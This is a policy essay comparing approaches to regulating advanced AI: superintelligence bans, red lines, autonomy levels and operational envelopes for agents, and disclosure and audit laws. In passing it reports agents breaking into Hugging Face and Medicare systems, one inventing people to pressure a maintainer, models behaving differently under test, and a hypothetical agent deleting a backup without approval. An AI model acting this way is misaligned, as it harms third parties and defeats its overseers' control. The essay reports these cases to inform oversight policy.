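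Khanna's prohibition would end when its conditions are met, while the Sanders–Casar ban has no end date. A conditional ban fits the argument from irreversibility better. If a system is prohibited because nobody can show it to be safe, the reason for the ban lapses once somebody can. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in a statement quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), support keeping the prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A permanent ban needs a further reason, such as a belief that no demonstration of safety could be good enough.

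Neither the House nor the Senate version of the Sanders–Casar bill had left committee by late autumn. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants the ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Trump, who told the UN that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", could still veto a ban.

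### Do existing systems count as superintelligent?

The reach of the Sanders–Casar ban depends heavily on its definition of artificial superintelligence, which a system can meet in either of two ways. It can exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, or it can have sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives these tests, and Stan describes the same alternatives in the text of the bill.

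The ban applies to any system that meets even one of its tests. It covers a system that outthinks people in law, chemistry and military strategy, even if that system runs on a sealed computer and can only print answers. It also covers a system that is useless at conversation but could design a deadly virus and direct a robotic laboratory to make and release it. If the sponsors had required a system to meet every test, the ban would cover neither of these.

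It is hard to say whether existing systems pass the first test. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar proposed it on 3 September, set a lower bar: a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Leading chatbots arguably met that definition already, since they can match an ordinary adult at translating a letter, summarising a contract, writing a small program and many other tasks. Twenty days later, the wording no longer included "match", and "most" had replaced "a broad range".

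The newer wording still does not specify which people the system should be compared with. If the comparison is with a typical adult, and the domains are kinds of desk work, there is a reasonable case that the best models of 2026 already qualify. If the comparison is with the leading specialist in each field, that claim is much harder to defend. The answer also depends on how a regulator divides human thought into domains, because "most" requires a count, and medicine could be counted as one domain or as forty.

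No public evidence shows that any existing system meets the second test. Agents have broken into servers, and one in the British tests invented people to pressure a software maintainer. Those skills might help a system disempower humanity, but they are very far from enough, and nobody can safely run an experiment that would settle whether a system could do it. The sponsors include overthrowing the federal government as an example, which makes the test somewhat easier to meet.

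The bill also covers what it calls precursor characteristics, and existing systems are much more exposed to these provisions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics, which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Crowell & Moring says the bill defines superintelligence by the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. This conflicts with the sponsors' account, and the firm may have taken these abilities from the list of precursors.

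The agents at Hugging Face plainly could enter secured systems without authorisation, and the one that invented people could deceive humans. If the ban applies to every system with even one of these capacities, it applies to products on sale today. In the summary Stan cites, a system's ability to change its own functions is a warning sign for the new department to watch for, rather than grounds for a ban. This difference could decide whether several of the largest AI companies may keep selling their main products.

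The temporary pause instead covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), a threshold the EU's AI Act also uses to identify the most capable models. The Standard reports that the House bill would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems during the pause, and from deploying unreleased ones. Unless the bill makes an exception, it would also prevent a developer from retraining a model to stop it from breaking into other people's computers.

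A British bill, drafted by ControlAI and introduced in September by Alex Sobel, a member of parliament, uses a definition that does not compare machines with people. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) gives the definition as a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This is closer to what supporters of a ban fear, and it does not require counting domains. However, it depends heavily on the word "serious", since an agent that gets around the block on a government statistics portal has circumvented an authority but hardly endangered national security.

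### Whether anyone can check

The World Economic Forum group says a good red line should be clear enough to measure, prohibit something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. The group admits that several of its own candidates fail these criteria. For example, whether advice on weapons is dangerous depends on how much the person asking already knows.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the wording of a prohibition matters. One of the group's candidate lines forbids AI systems to break into computer systems without authorisation, and the attack crossed it. The IDAIS line covers only cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and lawyers could argue for years about whether an attack meets that threshold. The stricter line is also clearer, because an inspector needs to know only whether the agent had permission, not how much harm it caused.

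Supporters say that vagueness is a reason to do more drafting, and the OECD essay describes a method. Regulators would first describe definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication suits this method because copying is an identifiable act. Power-seeking is harder, according to the essay. An agent that asks for more computing time to finish a legitimate task has increased its power a little, and someone must decide how large an increase to allow.

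Even when a line is clear, developers may be unable to prove that a system will not cross it. The OECD essay concludes that developers of current language models probably cannot. Engineers do not understand the inner workings of these models well enough, and people keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards.

The essay would keep the requirement anyway. Nuclear regulators set the failure rate they will tolerate before anyone knows how to build a plant that safe, and a company that cannot meet it may not build. For AI, this approach would turn a narrow-sounding rule against self-replication into a ban on most of today's language models, at least until someone invents a kind that engineers can verify. Some supporters would welcome that, but a government that agrees to a few specific red lines may not realise that it is also agreeing to halt the industry. IDAIS is less strict because it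 would accept rigorous testing as well as mathematical proof, though testing is weaker evidence when a model may behave differently once it detects a test.

Checking computing power is easier. Training on the scale of the American bill's threshold takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments could locate and monitor. But computing power is only a proxy for danger. Participants at the Future Society's meeting warned that better algorithms could deliver the same capabilities with far less of it. The bill would have the department's head adjust the threshold every year, which helps, but companies could lobby over those adjustments.

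The bill's sponsors changed its definition of superintelligence within three weeks, which weakens the claim that red lines are hard to bargain away. The experts at the meeting also expected governments and companies to cite national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough. Still, a legal prohibition would be firmer than what companies now offer. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if safeguards fell behind. Each company wrote its own condition and decides when it applies.

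### Precedents, and rivals who do not sign

IDAIS cites the Cold War, when scientists and governments from hostile blocs cooperated to avert nuclear catastrophe. Two other weapons treaties are closer models because they prohibit whole categories of technology. They show that states can agree on red lines, and their records suggest that states comply better when inspectors check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a vast secret weapons programme. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit military sites and civilian chemical plants. Its members have destroyed the stockpiles they declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

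An important difference between AI and these precedents is its commercial value. Few companies ever made money from nerve gas, whereas frontier models are among the most valuable products in the world, and the training that makes a model good at fixing software also makes it good at attacking software. The chemical treaty shows that inspectors can work inside a profitable industry, but they look for particular substances, and no laboratory test identifies a model's tendency to deceive.

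If one country bans superintelligence on its own, others may still build it. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replies that no other industry is free to set its own tolerance for risk, which is fair but does not address what rival countries might do. The bill does more to address this, because it would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban and to using export controls, which restrict sales of key technology abroad, against anyone still building superintelligence. IDAIS proposes to let developers sell in global markets only if their home country's rules pass an international audit, so a country that stayed out of the agreement would lose customers.

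Supporters also question whether a country that stays out would gain anything. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the first country to build one loses along with everyone else. This argument persuades only people who already believe such a system would be uncontrollable. Trump sees superintelligence as a prize, holding that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The leaders of two frontier developers take a position in between. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same. Both would need a way to know that the others had done so, which no government can yet provide.

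## The case for limits graded by task and setting

Even under a ban on superintelligence, somebody would have to decide whether the manufacturer's invoice agent may pay suppliers on its own, up to what amount, and what would justify raising that amount. Supporters of graded limits think that safety depends mostly on decisions like these. They would start an agent with little autonomy in a narrow setting, collect evidence of how it behaves there, and extend its autonomy only as far as the evidence supports. If the agent or the setting changes, the old evidence may no longer apply, so the agent would lose some autonomy until somebody had gathered more.

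Someone who favours grading limits by task and setting can still want a few red lines. But this view conflicts with the blanket rule against fully autonomous agents that Mitchell and her colleagues favour, because such an agent may be harmless in a sealed simulation. It also conflicts with letting each customer switch off approvals whenever the approvals become annoying.

### What carries over from self-driving vehicles

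The model for graded limits comes from the car industry. Engineers design an automated vehicle to drive itself in a set of conditions called its operational design domain, which can include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. One car's domain might be motorways in dry weather and daylight.

Engineers can test each of those conditions. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, they must then show that the vehicle drives safely within the conditions and detects when they no longer hold. The vehicle must then hand control back to a human driver or reach a state of minimum risk, for example by stopping at the roadside. If the engineers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, they may have to narrow the conditions.

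Regulators have adopted much of this approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the rules on 24 June. They require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The process was slow. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules arrived a decade after early predictions of widespread self-driving had failed to come true. That pace may discourage AI developers, who release new models every few months.

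In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued for extending the idea to AI in general. Nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every use, she wrote, because there are too many. Aviation regulators avoid the same difficulty by certifying individual aircraft designs rather than flying machines in general. She proposed that assessors examine a model separately for each intended use, looking at who is involved, which parts of the system could cause harm, and what data or money is at stake. The invoice agent would need one assessment for paying suppliers and another if the manufacturer wanted it to screen job applicants.

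Other parts of the method fit software agents poorly. A car can detect rain with a sensor, but no instrument can detect that an invoice dispute is unlike any the agent has handled before. Stopping safely is also harder for an agent. A car can pull over, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave customer records split between two machines.

The domain can be enormous. The international standard for describing driving domains, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, mainly concerns vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, because a level 5 vehicle's domain is unlimited. An agent with a vague instruction and open web access starts with a nearly unlimited domain, much like a level 5 vehicle. OpenAI's agent had permission to search the web when it entered the Medicare portal, and that permission barely limited where it could go.

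The method has critics even for vehicles. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object that people describe a domain in human terms, while a machine-learning system works on arrays of numbers and may fail in situations no person would find difficult. In their example, an image-recognition model labels street art on a building as a bus. They warn that refining the written description can create false confidence, and would rather probe the trained system to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible that is. The problem is probably worse for language models, because a task such as "routine correspondence with suppliers" is much less clearly defined than a driving condition such as fog.

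### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user leads; the agent helps on request | Controls the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, and they divide the work | Edits the plan or takes over at any time |
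| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or faces a consequential action | Approves, rejects or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the logs; can only switch it off |

To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, the paper follows one agent through all five levels with the same model, tools and request. The task is to write a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the agent tells the user that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides to skip it. At level 4, it asks for a password when it reaches a login screen. At level 5, it tries one solution after another until it gets past an obstacle or avoids it. This persistence is useful in a sealed environment, but it led to a break-in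 at the Medicare portal, where the obstacle was somebody else's access control.

Levels could also help courts decide who pays for damage. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, borrows from British law on automated vehicles, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer when the car drives itself. The brief proposes five levels for agents. Liability would stay largely with the user at the lowest two, start to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, and fall more heavily on them at level 5. This would give developers a financial reason to build approval steps and emergency overrides.

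### What an autonomy certificate would record

A customer cannot easily confirm that an agent sold as level 3 operates at that level. Feng and colleagues therefore propose autonomy certificates, issued by an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute, METR or a private company. The developer would give this body a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the evidence.

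The certificate would record the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its technical specification (the model, instructions and tools) and its operating environment. The developer would store the certificate with the agent's other data, where other developers and their agents could read it. A change to the specification or the environment could invalidate the certificate. For instance, if the invoice agent gained a tool for editing the supplier database, its developer would have to apply again. Minor changes might go through a faster review.

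The proposed test is less convincing than the certificate. Assessors would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help and class it as level 5 if it reached a chosen success rate. Otherwise they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeded, and set the level by the help it had needed. But an agent can need help because it is incompetent, so the test mixes capability back into a measure meant to exclude it. A reckless agent that never asks permission and keeps failing could get a low autonomy rating. Assessors would also need to see what the agent does when it could ask permission but has a reason not to.

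### Choosing a level by what could go wrong

Zheng and colleagues object that user roles alone do not help an organisation weigh the consequences of a mistake. Their framework separates what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1, a simple model or tool, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. That rating caps the autonomy they can allow, from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where people only set policies. The reviewers then consider whether the risk is acceptable at a given level and choose a lower one if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the application.

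ExxonMobil has applied the framework to two of its systems. One repairs gaps in sensor data from oil drilling. Each component is rated C3, but the reviewers rated the whole system C4 because the components together can find a gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair. The company limits the system to A3, under which a person supervises it and approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), because choosing a part of the wrong size is hard to reverse once the part is down a well.

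These cases show that a large company can use the method, but not yet that it prevents accidents. Zheng and colleagues leave a wider evaluation to future work. They also count the data repairs as reversible, while warning that a bad repair can introduce errors silently. Someone has to notice an error before they can reverse it, so reviewers should ask how quickly a mistake would be found as well as whether it could be undone.

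These reviewers work for the company that wants to use the agent, whereas an autonomy certificate would come from an independent body. The two methods could work together, with the company choosing a level of autonomy based on its consequences and the independent body checking that the agent stays at that level.

### The operational envelope

A level is too coarse to decide whether a particular run stayed within its limits. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, offer a more exact tool, the operational envelope, which has five parts:

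- Π, the actions the agent may take;
- Σ, the domain in which it may work;
- Φ, the invariants, or conditions that must hold throughout;
- Γ, the rules that govern its decisions, such as regulations;
- Λ, its level of autonomy.

A run consists of states and actions. At step *i*, the agent finds things in state *sᵢ* and takes action *aᵢ*. The run complies only if, at every step:

*aᵢ* ∈ Π, and domain(*sᵢ*) ⊆ Σ, and *φ*(*sᵢ*) holds for every *φ* in Φ, and *γ*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) holds for every *γ* in Γ.

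A run is compliant when every action is on the permitted list, every step lies within the domain, and every invariant and rule holds. A single failure makes the whole run non-compliant. In this framework, the autonomy level Λ determines how many tests an agent must face and how high the pass mark is, but it is not part of the compliance condition, so an organisation that wants a person to approve a particular action must write that approval into the rules.

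Suppose the manufacturer wants an agent to move its order database from an old server to a new one over a weekend. It writes this envelope:

- **Permitted actions:** save a backup, create tables, copy orders, compare tables, delete files, ask the administrator, and switch the order software to the new server.
- **Domain:** the order database and its backups, on either server. The payroll records on the old server are outside it.
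- **Invariant:** at least one database holds every order.
- **Rules:** delete a backup only with the administrator's approval; switch servers only when the tables match and the administrator has approved.
- **Autonomy:** act alone within these limits, and ask when unsure.

The agent starts on Friday night, and nobody is watching.

| Step | What the agent does | Action permitted | Within domain | Invariant holds | Rules hold |
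|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves a backup of the old database on the new server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Creates empty tables on the new server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Copies 61,000 of 80,000 orders, until the disk is full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Deletes the backup to make room | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| 5 | Copies the other 19,000 orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

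Nineteen of the twenty checks pass, but the run fails at step 4. When step 5 began, the old database was still the only complete copy of the company's orders, and if the old server had failed then, 19,000 of them would have been lost. The agent would still get full marks on a test of the result alone, because the administrator finds a complete new database on Monday.

The form of the limit affects when a check can catch the problem. Suppose the manufacturer had written the backup requirement as the invariant "once copying has begun, a backup exists". The backup still existed when the agent chose to delete it, so the invariant would have held at step 4 and failed at step 5, after the deletion. A rule applies to the action and the state together, so software can check it before the action runs and block a violation. The manufacturer could also have left "delete files" off the permitted list.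 With that list enforced, the agent would have stopped at the full disk and had to ask for a bigger one.

Tuan and Sanyal would test an agent against its envelope before release and record the result in a signed "Trust Certificate". An agent that passed at least 95% of the test scenarios could go into use, one that passed between 80% and 95% would need a person's approval, and a lower score would block it. They describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screening new customers missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. The pre-release check found the cause, a faulty setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names.

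The evidence for the certificate is otherwise thin. Their best method of generating tests covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements, about half of the 95% coverage they want for a certificate, and no agent in the pilot reached the pass mark for approval. They call the pass marks illustrative. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform they studied. The pass mark also counts all scenarios equally, so an agent could earn approval while failing one test in twenty, even if the failed test was the one with the deleted backup.

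### Tasks that resist a complete list

The migration was an easy case because an administrator could write down nearly everything the agent needed to do. Many people want agents for work whose steps they cannot specify in advance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation, and driving is a narrower job than finding out why sales fell. If the formal description that Tuan and Sanyal use to generate tests omitted a regulation, no certificate based on that description would cover compliance with that regulation.

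Supporters reply that an envelope can list what an agent may do and block everything else, so its author doesn't have to imagine every possible misdeed. The British testers never told their agents to leave real people alone, but they wouldn't have needed to if the agents could have reached only the simulated network. That restriction would also have kept the testers from learning some of what the agents could do. Experts usually write driving domains by hand, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving them from data, which might reveal conditions the experts had overlooked.

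The reply works where people can divide a job into known actions. For a personal assistant that must deal with any website, a list of permitted actions long enough to be useful would be too long to check and would permit plenty of harm. An organisation can still grade individual actions, such as letting the assistant compare flights freely but requiring approval before it buys a ticket, though it cannot truthfully claim to have tested the whole domain.

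### Changes after certification

A certificate describes an agent as it was on the day of the test, but developers then update models, customers add tools, and suppliers redesign their websites. Tuan and Sanyal would tie each certificate to exact versions of the code, the model and the formal description of the industry's rules. A change to any of these would void the certificate, which would also have an expiry date.

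If every security fix voids the certificate, a company may postpone fixes to keep its agent running. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor changes, which would help, but somebody has to decide which changes are minor. Ryan and McDermid point out that retraining can substantially change where a system actually works, even when its written domain stays the same.

Car regulation suggests a partial answer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft UN rules required manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and revise their account of the hazards based on what they learned. An agent's operator could do the same and lower the agent's autonomy while assessors examine an update. ExxonMobil's drilling-data system could drop from A3 to A2, where it would recommend repairs for people to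 carry out. The company would lose some convenience but could install the update at once. This approach works only if the customer knows that the model has changed, and it may not know if the developer updates the model on its own servers.

### When approval becomes a habit

Graded limits rely heavily on people saying no when they should, so the clerk who stops reading payment requests is a serious problem. If the invoice agent sends 400 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, the clerk would need three hours and twenty minutes a day for them, on top of other work. Approval fatigue can turn a level 4 agent into a level 5 agent without anyone changing a setting.

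Feng and colleagues treat this "rubber stamping" as an open problem. They also worry that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get approval for riskier actions. One of their examples shows that an agent's level may be a poor measure of its danger. In it, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, and a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do the same. A safety test based on what each can do unaided would rate the level 4 agent safer, though in practice the risks are similar.

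One problem is that organisations add a "human in the loop" without defining the job. Khlaaf notes that this lack of detail hides the risks, and she lists "warm body" among the roles such people can end up playing. A clerk who cannot see the original invoice, or who has no authority to delay a payment, is close to being a warm body.

The best reply is to ask the clerk for fewer approvals. Software can enforce payment caps and check invoices against orders, so the clerk needs to see only the cases that are large, unusual or hard to undo. With ten requests a day, the same three hours and twenty minutes would allow twenty minutes each. The manufacturer could occasionally insert a bad request to test whether the clerk catches it. The agent or its software must still choose which ten cases to send, and Feng and colleagues warn that agents may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential.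 Fixed rules, such as sending every change of bank details to the clerk, are safer than letting the model choose.

### Agents that meet other agents

Two agents can each stay within their operating limits and still cause harm together. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders extra steel whenever prices rise, to get ahead of the next increase, and its supplier's agent raises prices whenever orders increase. Each purchase and price change complies with the rules, but the manufacturer stockpiles steel at ever higher prices. Certifying either agent on its own would do little to prevent this, even if the certificate were accurate.

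Engineers usually reason about a combined system by showing that each part behaves properly as long as the others meet certain assumptions, and then showing that all the assumptions hold. Tuan and Sanyal explain that agents built on language models undermine this method because the same message can produce different responses. One of their suggestions is to allow the combined system only the actions that fall within every member's envelope. In the steel case, one agent is allowed to buy and the other to set prices, so the two might share no useful action.

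*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts the problem by who has authority over the agents. When one organisation governs them all, it can test and restrict the whole system, as ExxonMobil did when it rated its drilling-data components together. OpenAI had the same authority over the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Certifying each agent separately would have missed the message board they used to cooperate.

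When several organisations share a platform, none can control the others' agents, so they need common rules, and certificates are more useful. The manufacturer could instruct its agent to deal only with agents certified at level 4 or below, so that a person at the supplier must approve consequential actions. The platform could also halt trading when prices move too fast, which neither company could do alone.

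On the open internet, agents interact with unknown agents, and no central authority governs them all. An organisation can restrict its own agent to a narrow task, but it cannot make a stranger's agent carry a certificate or comply with one. Reid and colleagues conclude that no existing actor is responsible for some of the resulting risks.

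## The case for disclosure and audit duties on large developers

Supporters of disclosure and audit duties would regulate developers themselves. They want the largest ones to publish how they manage risk, report serious incidents by a deadline, protect employees who raise concerns, and let outsiders check the results. One reason is that a certificate for the manufacturer's invoice agent could lapse as soon as the developer replaced the model. Another is that most of the trouble in 2026 began in developers' own tests, where there was no customer and nothing to certify.

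Disclosure and audit duties leave a developer free to build what it likes. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted some of these duties, so supporters can cite existing laws, and anyone can check those laws for gaps.

### Why regulate the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the most developed argument for disclosure and audit duties on large developers. It was written before Ball joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Any law on frontier AI needs a trigger that determines who is covered. The trigger can be a property of the model, how the model is used, or a property of the company, such as its annual research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the company because the alternatives go out of date or miss the danger.

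Laws that target models usually determine which ones they cover by the number of computing operations used in training. A California bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by working on them for longer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at writing code, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting operations is also difficult, because regulators would have to decide whether to include the computing that produces artificial training data, or a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point.

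A law could instead apply to models that show some dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

Laws that target uses of AI spread the burden widely. Supporters of regulating developers argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small firm to write an impact assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. These laws also act too late for some risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to tell.

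Many risks cannot be traced to a single model. A rival government might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a developer might combine two models that are harmless on their own. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, staff had let an alert pass, and an inspector who examined only the model would not have discovered this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI resembles banking more than drugs, and write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". In their comparison, regulators approve each drug because a drug seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because it can make a safe product dangerous overnight by changing how it operates. Their sample trigger for regulation would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American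 firms build frontier systems.

There are still arguments for basing regulation on computing power. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that training computation correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from larger training runs, governments could roughly predict what the next model would do from the resources that went into it. A company's research budget is much less useful for making that prediction.

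A spending trigger would also miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged this possibility in the findings of their 2025 law and wrote that they might then need to legislate again. The harder problem is that the regulated company holds the evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the public's reliance on developers for this information may be disturbing, but they expect it to continue even if independent testing grows substantially. If they are right, effective regulation will depend on getting developers to report their evidence completely and honestly.

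### What the laws require

California was the first state to act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to the stricter SB 1047. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

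The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) combines a model trigger with a company trigger. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would not be subject to them, although it would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test.

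A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

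"Catastrophic risk" has a high threshold. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

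New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a common regulatory model for the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked specificity. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

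California then enacted two laws about the people who audit AI, both on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and will bar anyone outside it from conducting audits for compliance with state law (summarised in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

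The EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats this category as similar, but not identical, to "frontier models". The code of practice offers one way to comply. Its signatories write a safety framework, assess four named risks, including loss of control, and send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

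| Law | Who is covered | What they publish | Deadline for incident reports | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500m revenue | Framework; report with each model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; attorney general sues | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
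| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration details; annual reports go to the state | None | Government Operations Agency | Loss of approval or registration | Criteria by 1 January 2028; register by 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
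| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a redacted audit report each year | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Independent auditor; emergency agency; attorney general | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Summaries where needed; full reports go to the regulator | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

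### Differences in the small print

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July security incident did not grasp what a team there had seen in May. Under California's wording, OpenAI could argue that it had discovered nothing until somebody connected the evidence. The New York and Illinois wording makes that argument harder, because the test is what the facts showed.

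New York has come closest to supervising AI developers the way regulators supervise banks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) places a dedicated office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that large developers will file disclosure statements every two years and pay fees to fund the office, which may consider adding further reporting duties. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no express power to inspect a developer.

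Only Illinois requires audits. New York's bill originally included them, but legislators took them out, according to MultiState. Under SB 813, California is building a profession of approved auditors, but developers are expressly free not to hire one. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argues in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California has to lead because the federal government is "unable or unwilling" to assess these risks.

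The American penalties are small. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old tests, so California's maximum for one violation would pay for less than two days of that work. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. Even so, a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident has far more to fear from the EU, where a developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million.

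### What an independent audit can establish

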